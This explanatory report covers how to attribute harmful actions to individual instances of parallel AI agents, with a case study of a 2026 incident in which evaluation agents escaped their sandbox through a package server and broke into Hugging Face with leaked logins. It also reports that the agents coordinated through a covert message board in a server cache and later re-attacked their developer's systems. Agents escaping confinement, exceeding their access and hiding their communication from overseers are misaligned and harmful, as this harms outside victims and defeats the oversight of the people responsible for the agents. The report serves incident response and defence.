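# Executable Identity and Behavioral Provenance: Attributing Actions Among Parallel Agent Instances

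## What it means to attribute an action to one instance

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, send messages, query databases, and call other programs. Many copies of one agent can run at once from the same software, each on its own assignment, and operators often let them all log in to other systems under a single name. When one copy does damage, investigators have to work out which one did it. Investigators of computer intrusions have long faced a similar problem, tracing an attack to a machine, then to an account, then perhaps to a person. Copies make the problem harder because they start out identical, so most of the traits an investigator would normally use to tell suspects apart are the same for every copy.

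An *instance* is one running copy of a model together with the software that lets it act. A *run* is one instance's work on one assigned task, from launch to termination, and a *responder* is a person, or an AI system working for one, who investigates an incident and contains it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) instead ties an instance to a user and a context window (the text the model has in front of it), so asking a chatbot to regenerate its reply creates a new instance. That definition suits chatbots, but for an agent that can delete files, the running copy is the more useful unit because a responder can stop it.

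According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, when an agent causes harm, investigators need to determine which system was responsible and on whose authority it acted. The update also reports that work on identifiers for single instances is at an early stage and that nobody can yet assess how practical they are.

### What "which agent did it?" can ask for

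The broadest way to attribute an action is to name the model behind it. A hospital's billing agent and a student's homework helper can both call the same model, so knowing the model mostly helps responders work out which company to contact, and it doesn't help with that if anyone can download the model.

A software build is a narrower category, consisting of one version of the agent program with its tools, standing instructions and settings. If Tuesday's build has a faulty delete command and Monday's does not, knowing which build was involved may be enough to fix the fault. But it isn't enough to identify which copy used the command, because every copy started from Tuesday's build has the same faulty command.

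An action can also be attributed to a process, which is a program running on some machine, or to a container, which is an isolated environment that holds a process and its files. Operators can kill a container, which makes this level attractive to a responder who needs to act quickly. But operators also reuse containers, so one that deleted a file at noon may be running a different, harmless job by 12:10. The model often runs elsewhere, on a vendor's hardware, and *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. An action can therefore involve at least two machines, and identifying them does not identify the run that took it.

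One task can also involve several runs. A coordinating program may split "archive last year's orders" among five runs, or start a second run after the first one crashes. In these cases, knowing the task isn't enough to tell which run took an action. The task may also be unknown even when the run is known, for example if a log records that run 117 sent an email but nobody kept the instruction it received.

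Finally, responders may want to identify what the law calls the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf the agent ran. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "principal attribution failure" for cases where responders have identified the agent at fault but cannot connect it to anyone accountable. This can happen when several people share the service account the agent used, or when nobody owns that account. It can also happen when the agent serves many people and the organization keeps no record of whom each task was for, or when the organization's identity system never linked agents to owners.

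Conversely, a vendor may trace an attack to a customer account with forty agents running and still not know which agent acted. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) define agent attribution as finding the operator responsible for deploying the agent, which is a reasonable goal for a victim seeking redress. They also observe that one operator runs many agents at once and that one task can spawn several agents and sessions, so identifying the operator may leave most of the technical question unanswered. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an action to a human principal "thin" identity and compare it to the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. They argue that even this link requires telling AIs apart, because otherwise one agent's action may be attributed to another agent's principal.

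A story set in 2030 illustrates why it is hard to attribute an action to one instance. An agent offers to speed up a household's slow internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The agent spawns seventeen copies of itself and enlists other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. One AI in the chain had approved a proposed routing under a model name and build number. Nobody claims the AI as theirs, and the cheap agents that probed the router no longer exist. The household knows which model and build approved the routing, but that information is of little use.

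"Did it" is also ambiguous when agents delegate work to each other. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, and B uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A initiated the task, so an investigator can identify the executor without learning how the call came about. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, separately records who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. A summary such as "the agent decided X" omits these distinctions, so a reader can't tell whether the agent chose X or was ordered to do it.

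### What copies have in common

A *hash* is a short value that a program computes from a file. According to the *hash function* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, the value depends on the file's entire contents and can serve as its fingerprint. Its length is the same for files of any size, and with an approved function nobody can feasibly find two different files that share a hash. Unlike human fingerprints, which differ even between identical twins, a hash is the same for every copy of a file.

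A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer signs the data with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a properly implemented signature provides assurance of origin and integrity, meaning that the data came from the holder of the private key and nobody has altered it since. A publisher's signature on a program is equally valid for every copy. A running program can also sign its own messages, but if all the copies hold the same private key, a valid signature could have come from any of them.

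A *credential* is what a person or program presents to another system to establish who it is. Most definitions in NIST's entry for *credential* describe it as binding an identity to a card, token or other authenticator that someone holds, and one covers organizations, services and devices as well as people. An agent typically has a password, key or token for a *service account*, an account that belongs to software rather than a person. An operator can give every copy of the agent the same one. Chan and colleagues find the usual alternatives too coarse as well, because access tokens generally identify a user or a device, and user accounts separate only the activities of different users. Lending the agent a person's login is worse. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns that every downstream log then shows the agent's actions as that person's.

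*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines a *log* as a record of events in an organization's computing systems, made up of entries that each describe one event, and lists investigating malicious activity among the uses of logs. Two hundred copies of an agent can share one hash, one signature and one credential, but each copy takes its own actions, which a log can record separately.

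Whether a log can attribute an action to one instance depends on what each entry contains. Nian and colleagues describe an audit log that registers a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. A log can also merge the copies of an agent without anyone having decided that it should. If the "agent" field holds the name of a shared service account, the log identifies all the copies as one agent. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) analyzes record systems of this general sort, which apply an undeclared rule of sameness even though every individual record is correct and no contradiction appears. Case's audit detects records that a system wrongly splits, but it misses wrongly merged records, which are the problem with a shared account.

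Useful logs may also belong to another organization. According to Chocron and colleagues, the victim sees the harmful actions and the network traffic, while the model vendor holds the session and account records but does not see what the agent did outside the vendor's systems. They note that the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was attributed only when the two companies' investigations connected.

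### Four signals

Responders can draw on four signals to get from an action back to a run.

*Signing* means using a private key to vouch for a piece of software or a message from a running program. A valid signature ties the software or message to the key, and through the key to whoever is supposed to hold it.

A run's *launch context* consists of its start time, host machine, parent process, software version and configuration, and the person or service that ordered the launch. It can distinguish copies that started at different times or in different places, if a system recorded these details.

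*Task binding* is a link between a run's actions and its assigned task, recorded by a system the agent cannot access. A responder can use it to check which runs had tasks that gave them a reason to use the damaged system.

*Input lineage* is the chain of prompts, files, messages and tool results that led to an action. For instance, it may show that a run deleted a file after reading a web page with a hidden instruction to do so.

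*Executable identity* is evidence of what program is running or which credential it holds, and includes signing and file hashes. *Behavioral provenance* is evidence of how an action came about, including who launched the run, for what task, what it read and what it did. Launch context, task binding and input lineage belong to this second category. The categories overlap a little, since a launch record normally includes the software version. The overlap could grow if operators issued a new credential for each instance and each task, because that credential would provide some of both kinds of evidence. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the data that make up an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. They list linking actions to agent identities and tracking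 prompts and data sources as separate areas of interest.

### Two hundred runs and a deleted table

Suppose a company starts 200 runs from one signed image, a file that packages the agent program with what it needs to run. All 200 runs use the same service credential. At 14:03, one run deletes a table in the production database, which serves real customers. The database log records the time, the service account and the delete command.

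The *candidate set* is the group of runs that the evidence has not yet ruled out. It starts with 200 runs, and a signal can be measured by how much it shrinks the set. NIST defines the entropy of a secret, such as a password, as the amount of uncertainty an attacker faces in determining its value. Entropy is usually stated in bits, and a secret with n bits of entropy is as uncertain as a random string of n binary digits. Here, the responder is trying to determine which run acted. If all 200 runs are equally suspect, the uncertainty is log2(200), or about 7.6 bits, and a signal that cuts the set from N candidates to M removes log2(N/M) bits.

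The signature on the shared image and the service credential each leave all 200 candidates, so each removes log2(200/200), or zero bits, of uncertainty. Both may help to exclude outsiders, such as an employee at a keyboard or a tampered copy of the program. If a task record shows that only eight of the 200 runs had work involving that table, it removes log2(200/8), or about 4.6 bits, and leaves 3 bits.

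Bits from different signals do not simply add up. Suppose the database log also includes a network address, which belongs to a machine that hosted 25 of the 200 runs. Taken alone, the address removes 3 bits, which is exactly the uncertainty the task record left. If the eight runs that match the task record were on eight different machines, the two records together identify one run, but if the scheduler put all eight on the same machine, the address adds nothing.

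Treating every run as equally suspect is also a simplification. Suppose the evidence makes one run 50% likely to be the culprit and leaves the other 50% spread evenly over the remaining 199. The uncertainty falls to about 4.8 bits without ruling out any run, and a responder who acts against the most likely run will still be wrong half the time. A more serious limitation is that the arithmetic assumes the evidence is true. If the task record is wrong and the culprit was among the 192 runs it excluded, the record still counts as 4.6 bits of information in the calculation.

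### How sure a responder has to be

How many bits of uncertainty a responder needs to remove depends on what they plan to do next. Chocron and colleagues list what a vendor can do once it has found the session and the account: investigate, warn the operator, restrict or terminate the deployment, preserve evidence, or respond to legal process. For the deleted table, the urgent job is to stop the responsible run before it deletes something else, which requires little certainty about which run it is. If the task record is right, pausing all eight candidates will stop it, but will also interrupt the seven other runs. Terminating one of the eight at random has a one-in-eight chance of stopping the right run and may destroy evidence.

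Revoking access can require even less information. If the runs share a credential, the responder can revoke it without knowing which of the 200 was at fault. But the other 199 runs also lose that access, including any doing work the company cannot easily interrupt, and the run at fault may still have another working credential.

When a responder is looking for what else the run touched, it is safer to keep too many candidate runs than too few. Searching the activity of eight runs takes longer than searching one, but if the search leaves out the run that made the deletion, that run's other damage stays in place. The responder also needs the record of the whole run, before and after 14:03, not just the entry for the deletion.

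Correcting the cause requires the most information. The company has to know whether the run was carrying out a badly written task, reacting to something it had read or using a faulty tool, because each needs a different repair. The company might find a fault in the shared build without identifying the run. But if the cause was in one run's task or inputs, blaming the wrong run means rewriting a harmless instruction and leaving the harmful one in place for the next launch.

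## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was traced to particular agent runs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The case resembles the deleted table, except that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs instead of 200. The damage was also at another company, which didn't know whose agents had broken in.

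The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, some agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a server meant to supply them with software packages. They then used leaked logins to get into Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass the test, and compromised parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13.

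The two companies worked out on July 20 that the agents were OpenAI's. The first outside account of individual runs, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26. Two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wrote it with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research after spending six days on OpenAI's premises.

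### The right evaluation, left running

Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders had already identified the evaluation behind it. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many of a network's numbered entry points to see which ones respond. Responders linked the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required.

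This attribution was correct and precise enough to act on, because stopping the whole evaluation would have stopped whichever runs had swept the ports. The problem was how people interpreted it. Agent traffic knocked Artifactory offline late on July 4, and the next day responders found an unauthorized user account and add-ons that could run commands on the server. OpenAI reports that even then, the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

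OpenAI preserved the old server's storage and switched to a fresh copy on July 6, which wiped the old messages from the live system. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. By July 8, the agents had a new message board on the new server.

### How two investigations met

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. These agents ran on GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, because commercial models had refused to process the attack commands. The analysis produced a timeline and a list of stolen credentials but did not identify the attacker's model. Hugging Face suggested that it was either a commercial model tricked past its safeguards or a downloadable model without any. Both guesses were wrong, since most of the attacking agents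 ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16. At the time, OpenAI thought it might be a victim.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual calls involving the accounts and roles attached to Artifactory. The agents that triggered it were attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had shut the intruders out, and some of them ran on another unreleased model. They had regained control of Artifactory with keys that earlier agents had left in its cache. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face, and responders began stopping ExploitGym that afternoon without knowing of any link. The investigation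 that traced the Hugging Face intrusion therefore started from runs that had not carried it out.

They also found that an earlier run had attacked Artifactory using a file on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to an account there where agents had been keeping stolen data and tools. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from that account and contacted the company so that it could revoke and replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, and that the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had come up in its investigation.

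OpenAI found two credentials among its agents' files that Hugging Face had replaced while responding to the intrusion. The match suggested a link between the agents and that break-in, but it could have been a coincidence, because the agents had picked up some Hugging Face logins from a public dataset where anyone could have found them. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the two replaced credentials were among those logins. Its report concludes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

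A hostname is the name other computers use to reach a machine. This one belonged to a server OpenAI ran for its own research, so finding it in the victim's evidence pointed to OpenAI's network. The hostname could not establish who was using the server, because an outside hacker who had hijacked it to relay an attack would have left the same name.

The staging account is the strongest clue, because each company identified it from its own evidence. It belonged to an uninvolved user whose login had leaked in a public archive of pasted text, so two unrelated intruders could both have found it. But for the whole match to be a coincidence, an unrelated intruder would have had to take the same credentials, leave the name of OpenAI's server behind and use the same account, all within a few days. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement on July 21.

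All three clues concern things that many runs shared, so they could identify the organization but not individual runs. Containment did not require identifying individual runs. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on July 20, reported all workloads using the research model's family shut down by July 23, and stopped all training and use of the model on July 25. Identifying the runs would also have come too late to stop the main ones, because the eleven agents that METR lists as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped running by early July 12.

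### What the victim's records could show

Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. By then the company knew that the agents were OpenAI's, but it still described the attacker as a single agent. The link-sharing post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the timeline's phrase "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". An animated replay of the timeline also follows "the agent" from one system to the next. A month later, METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

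The singular is understandable, because if hundreds of runs send commands through one machine, the machine's log can look like the work of one busy attacker. Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 actions from logs on a code sandbox, dating from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. The sandbox was probably the one that OpenAI says its agents took over from a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used as a launchpad.

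How the agents controlled Hugging Face's servers also hid who was sending the commands. The compromised servers fetched commands from a shared file every five seconds and uploaded the results to a public dataset. In one case OpenAI describes, a run read stolen data from such a dataset without ever contacting the compromised servers. Those servers' records could show that the data had left them, but not that this run had received it.

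Such records can establish what happened and when. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day, with 3,779 on July 9 and a peak of 7,677 on July 11. The July 9 actions came two days before the agents got anything out of Hugging Face's servers, so the sandbox logs probably showed the company preparations that its own systems could not have recorded.

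Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, from September 2026, used only public information and found many previously unreported agent behaviors. But checking which run took an action still depends on records that OpenAI holds.

### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI's own records had a similar weakness. The company had given its agents an Artifactory credential so that they could install software, and it says that many research workloads shared that credential by design. Like the service credential in the deleted-table example, it provided zero bits of information for telling runs apart. It also let the agents write to the server, so they could build their first message board in May without hacking anything.

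On June 26, agents exploited a flaw to give the shared credential administrator access, then created two administrator accounts. Agents were also posting credentials on the message board at the time, so the run that created an account may not have been the only one to use it. An account's distinctive name therefore can't by itself show which run was acting, though it seems a better lead than a shared login.

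OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads when it rebuilt Artifactory, so the July message board did not depend on it. Removing the credential did not by itself give each run its own login. METR reports that agents could post to the new board with only the permissions needed to install packages, and that Artifactory was not designed to separate different users' activity. OpenAI's list of events also records successful anonymous access to the rebuilt server on July 8. OpenAI's report includes "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks that its network controls were supposed to address.

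### From a message to the run that wrote it

No login separated the runs, so METR and Redwood worked from what the agents had written. An agent posted a message by creating a directory in Artifactory's cache with the message as its name, and other agents read it by listing the directories. OpenAI exported the main board, a section of the cache with about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these had names beginning with "zz", a prefix that put the agents' messages at the top of the listing. Most were fragments of files, because directory names are short and a single file could take up thousands of them. After reassembling the fragments, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files.

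Many messages included a handle, a name that an agent had given itself, such as PHASEONE10841. The board did not verify handles, although some agents began signing their messages on July 13. Agents often based their handles on their tasks, and several runs could have the same task. The handles 23619B and 23619E, for example, differ only in the last letter, and METR believes the number refers to a task that both runs were working on.

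Investigators needed the transcripts to trace a message to a run. METR had about 1,300, each containing one run's reasoning, its tool calls (the commands the model gave to the software around it) and their results. For each message, investigators looked for the tool call that had created the directory, because the message's text would also appear in the transcript of a run that had only read it. AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the searching, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack.

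Tracing also made the handles more useful. METR was unsure at first whether each handle belonged to one agent. After tracing nearly every message it tried to, it concluded that each handle usually did, apart from some cases of mistaken identity.

OpenAI's list of key events gives times to the minute but mostly refers to the actors as "agents". METR's account has handles and approximate times. Three of the main steps appear in both:

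| Step | Time in OpenAI's list (UTC) | Handle and time in METR's account (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Posting working Hugging Face logins on the board | July 10, 09:41 | 38148c, about 09:40 |
| First getting a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data | July 11, 04:38 | 38148c, about 04:40 |
| First running a command on a Hugging Face server | July 11, 16:07 | JAN183411, about 16:00 |

METR took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines, which makes the close agreement between the accounts weaker confirmation. The accounts also differ on the first step, where OpenAI counts 14 valid logins and METR mentions two. Run 38148c probably looked for logins because another agent asked for them, so identifying the run that found them doesn't show which run started the search.

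### How complete the transcripts were

Investigators can trace a message only if they have its author's transcript, so the choice of transcripts mattered as much as the search. METR started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This method favored runs that did things the investigators already knew about.

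To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 random messages, leaving out file fragments. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could identify who wrote only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified who wrote six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for matches its search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the true share was roughly 30%. More than two-thirds of the activity was therefore missing from the first set.

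OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts from a wider and much simpler search. It searched the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 and kept every one that contained the board's name followed by "zz". Some were already in the first set, so the two sets together contain about 1,300 different transcripts.

METR repeated its test on the larger collection with 100 new messages and found the exact tool call for 93 of them. For six more, it identified a run but not the action, in some cases because the message came after the transcript broke off or during a stretch that a container reset had erased. It could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the runs in its collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity that week, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it.

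A sample of 100 is too small to give much more precision than that. With one failure in 100, the true share of messages written by known runs could be as low as about 95%, at the 95% confidence level. The 93 exact matches are consistent with a true figure from about 86% to 97%. These results are also consistent with a separate estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of the runs' activity after the runs found the board.

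A larger sample would also not reveal runs that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The wider search selected transcripts that mentioned the board, so it would miss these runs. The test started from messages on the board, so it could not count those misses as failures. OpenAI's first search also used other signs and may have caught some of these runs. They were probably rare, because the stolen logins and the tools for using them circulated on the board.

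### When each action happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover those with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a dated reply from a web server. It assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced in time. If the agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, step 105 is a quarter of the way through and gets the time 14:02:30, even if one of the other steps took eight minutes.

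METR tested this by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbors. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst error was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. METR's clock readings were right to within a few seconds, and its estimates from neighboring times were right to within a few minutes. Known times tend to cluster, so the large test is weak evidence of accuracy in long stretches without any.

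The main events can be put in order despite these errors, but a line in Hugging Face's log can't be matched to a run by time alone. The 7,677 actions Hugging Face recovered for July 11 averaged more than five a minute, so an error of one minute in either direction leaves about eleven possible matches. Matching the text of a message is much more reliable, because two runs are unlikely to produce the same long, specific message.

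### Two models and 700 participants

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the unreleased research model and about 5% were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, though it cannot rule out a few from other models. The wider transcript search returned 1,074 runs of the research model and 122 of Sol, a split closer to 90% and 10%. If both figures are right, Sol agents made up a smaller share of the attack than of the board.

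Five percent of 700 is 35 runs, and some of them did serious damage. OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server and that two others read private data. A responder who blamed only the research model and shut it down would have left these runs going.

The figure of 700 includes agents that helped with the attack without getting inside Hugging Face. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and flag agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed logins.

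### What METR did not investigate

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts METR read were from July 7 or later.

The agreement did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its plans to fix the problems. METR did not assess whether agents had used the board to attack targets unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion.

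Two of the limits matter most for attribution. The extent of the security compromise was out of scope, so METR traced messages and key steps to runs but did not try to match each of Hugging Face's 17,613 recorded actions to a run. The end date also excluded July 19, when agents set off the alert that eventually led OpenAI to Hugging Face. OpenAI says some of those agents ran on a different unreleased model, but METR could not check this because it had no transcripts from that day.

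## The case for identity first: signed software and a credential for each instance

METR and OpenAI traced messages to runs by searching transcripts weeks after the attack, but the transcripts had gaps and lacked exact times for most actions. Problems like these motivate the case for identity first. If every request carries proof of which instance made it, the receiving system can record that instance immediately, and nobody has to work it out later.

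Besides saving time, checking for proof when a request arrives lets a system refuse requests that have none, whereas a transcript search can only explain damage after it has happened. The organization that receives the request also keeps the proof. If each action in the July intrusion had been signed with a key unique to one run, Hugging Face could have sorted its records by key before it knew whose agents they were.

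That would have required Hugging Face to reject anyone who logged in without such a signature, since agents using stolen logins are unlikely to provide one by choice. The same rule might also have kept some of the agents out, because a login that requires a private key is harder to steal.

### Signed builds

A publisher signs a program by signing its hash. Before running the program, a machine can recompute the hash, check it against the signature, and refuse to start the program if they don't match. Signing works in much the same way for the images in which companies package their agents, where the hash is called a *digest*. Operators often refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", but a tag can later point to a different image, so a log has to include the digest to identify the build reliably.

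The signature and the digest rule out none of the 200 runs in the deleted-table example. They would help a little if the company had been partway through an update, with 120 runs on the new image and 80 on the old one. Proof that the request came from the old image would then leave 80 candidates and remove about 1.3 bits of uncertainty.

### Workload identity

A *workload identity* is a credential issued to a running program, not to a person. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is one framework for issuing them, and Booth and colleagues list it among the standards NIST might apply to agents. SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, makes two checks before issuing a credential.

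In the first step, called node attestation, a helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on. On a rented cloud machine, the proof can be a document signed by the cloud provider. On a company's own hardware, it can come from a security chip.

The other check, workload attestation, concerns the program. When a program requests a credential, the helper looks up facts about it, such as the account it runs under and the image it started from. These facts come from the operating system and the software that manages containers, so the program can't simply make them up. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* lists the evidence as the code image, the platform, and the "orchestration metadata" that launched the program. The helper then compares the facts with registrations the operator wrote in advance. A registration might assign the name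 "cleanup-agent" to any program running from a certain image under a certain account.

If the facts match, the program receives a short-lived credential, usually a certificate that ties the name to a public key. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and the helper renews them automatically. Nobody has to store a password in a configuration file, and a stolen certificate soon expires.

All 200 runs match the same registration, so they all get the name "cleanup-agent". This is usually what the operator wants. Any replica of an ordinary web service can answer the next request, and the scheduling software starts and stops replicas all day. A rule such as "the cleanup agent may write to the orders table" still applies when replicas are replaced, because it refers to the service and not to any one replica. But because the replicas share a name, the operator can't use it to tell them apart.

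The certificates can reveal slightly more than the name. When one registration covers all the runs, SPIRE's helper on each machine gives every matching program there the same certificate and private key, which differ from machine to machine. If the company had spread its 200 runs evenly over eight machines, the certificate's serial number would narrow the candidates to 25. But services often log only the name, and a network address would narrow the candidates just as much.

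An operator can also register each run separately, under a name that includes the run's number. SPIFFE allows this, but the operator then needs software that adds a registration whenever a run starts and removes it when the run ends.

### A key for each run

A more direct way to separate copies is for each run to generate its own key pair when it starts. The run keeps the private key and sends the public key to an authorization server. The server replies with a token that shows other systems what the run may access.

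Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points out that bearer tokens and fixed API keys therefore do not prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

*Proof of possession* makes a copied token much less useful by tying it to a key. In DPoP, one standard version, the token contains a hash of the run's public key. With each request, the run sends the token and a short message signed with its private key. The message contains the time, a unique identifier, the type of request, the destination address and a hash of the token. The receiving system checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token. It can also reject a message whose identifier it has already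 received. Someone who steals the token but not the private key cannot sign a valid message for a new request.

Proof of possession is the first of these mechanisms that can separate copies on one machine. If each of 200 runs has its own key pair, anyone can tell their signatures apart, even if the runs share an image, an account and a set of permissions. The receiving system has only the public key, so it could not have forged the signature, which helps if two companies later disagree about what happened.

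DPoP was designed to prevent token theft, however, and the operator decides whether each copy gets its own key. If the operator generates one key pair and builds it into the image, all 200 runs will prove possession of the same key.

DPoP's signed message also leaves out the body of the request. If agents reach the database through a web interface, the message can show which key sent a request to that interface at 14:03, but the signature does not cover the command to delete a table. Another standard, HTTP Message Signatures, can cover the body by signing a hash of it.

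ChatGPT's agent uses this standard to sign its web requests, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international agreement on priorities for AI safety research. A website can use the signature to tell the agent from an impersonator. The website could distinguish between users' sessions only if each session signed with its own key.

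### The deleted table, with and without separate keys

If all 200 runs share one credential, the responder still has 200 candidates, or about 7.6 bits of uncertainty. Examining the credential more carefully doesn't help, because every run would pass the same checks.

Now suppose each run has its own key. When run 86 starts, it generates a key pair, and the program that launched it stores a hash of the public key next to the run's number. At 14:03, the delete request passes through a gateway in front of the database, which checks the proof of possession and logs the same hash. The responder finds that hash in the log and looks up the matching run. This removes all 7.6 bits of uncertainty without anyone reading a transcript.

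The result depends on preventing runs from using each other's keys. If the 25 runs on one machine save their private keys in a folder they can all read, any of them could have used run 86's key. Even with a single key in the log, 25 candidates remain, or 4.6 bits of uncertainty. Keeping each key in a security chip or a separate signing program is safer, because a run can then request signatures but cannot copy the key. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud's agent platform applies a related idea by tying each agent's credentials to a trusted runtime environment so that agents cannot reuse stolen ones. The responder also needs the launch record to connect the key to run 86.

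### Revoking one run

Separate keys also make containment less disruptive, because the responder can revoke one and let the other 199 runs continue. Revoking the wrong key interrupts only one job, although the run at fault keeps its access until the responder revokes its key.

A run may keep its access after a responder revokes its token, because many services accept a token until it expires without checking whether its issuer has revoked it. Access could last up to five more minutes with a five-minute token, or up to an hour with a one-hour token. The responder may also have to stop the run itself, since the run may have other working logins.

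*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends building ways to quickly block, contain or terminate agent activity. It also recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, which makes separate identities easier to manage. If a container is deleted after one run, the next run cannot inherit its key.

### When an agent acts for someone else

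In the deleted-table example, the agents work for a company and use its account. When an agent works for a person, the receiving service must identify both the person whose authority the agent is using and the agent itself.

Suppose Priya's AI assistant starts a sub-agent to reschedule her meetings. If both agents use Priya's login, the calendar service records every change as hers.

OAuth token exchange, a published standard since January 2020, can put two identities in one token. The assistant sends Priya's token and its own to an authorization server and gets back a new token, in which the "sub" (subject) field names Priya and the "act" (actor) field names the assistant. When the assistant starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent can make another exchange. In the resulting token, the "act" field names the sub-agent and contains a second "act" field that names the assistant.

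What the calendar service receives depends on which token the sub-agent presents:

| Token the sub-agent presents | Person named | Agents named |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's own token | Priya | None |
| The assistant's token | Priya | The assistant |
| A new token from a second exchange | Priya | The sub-agent, with the assistant as an earlier actor |

Only the token from the second exchange lets the calendar service distinguish the sub-agent from the assistant. Even that token may not identify an instance. If the assistant starts ten sub-agents and the "act" field contains "calendar-agent" for each, the service can't tell them apart. Under the standard, the operator chooses how specific the name is. An operator could put a run's own identifier in the field and tie the token to that run's key, which would identify both Priya and the run.

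Under the standard, services should base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat the chain of earlier actors as information only. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) calls the result "a delegation chain nobody enforces yet". If the assistant is on the calendar's list of banned agents but the sub-agent is not, the assistant's nested name should not block the request, though it is still useful to an investigator.

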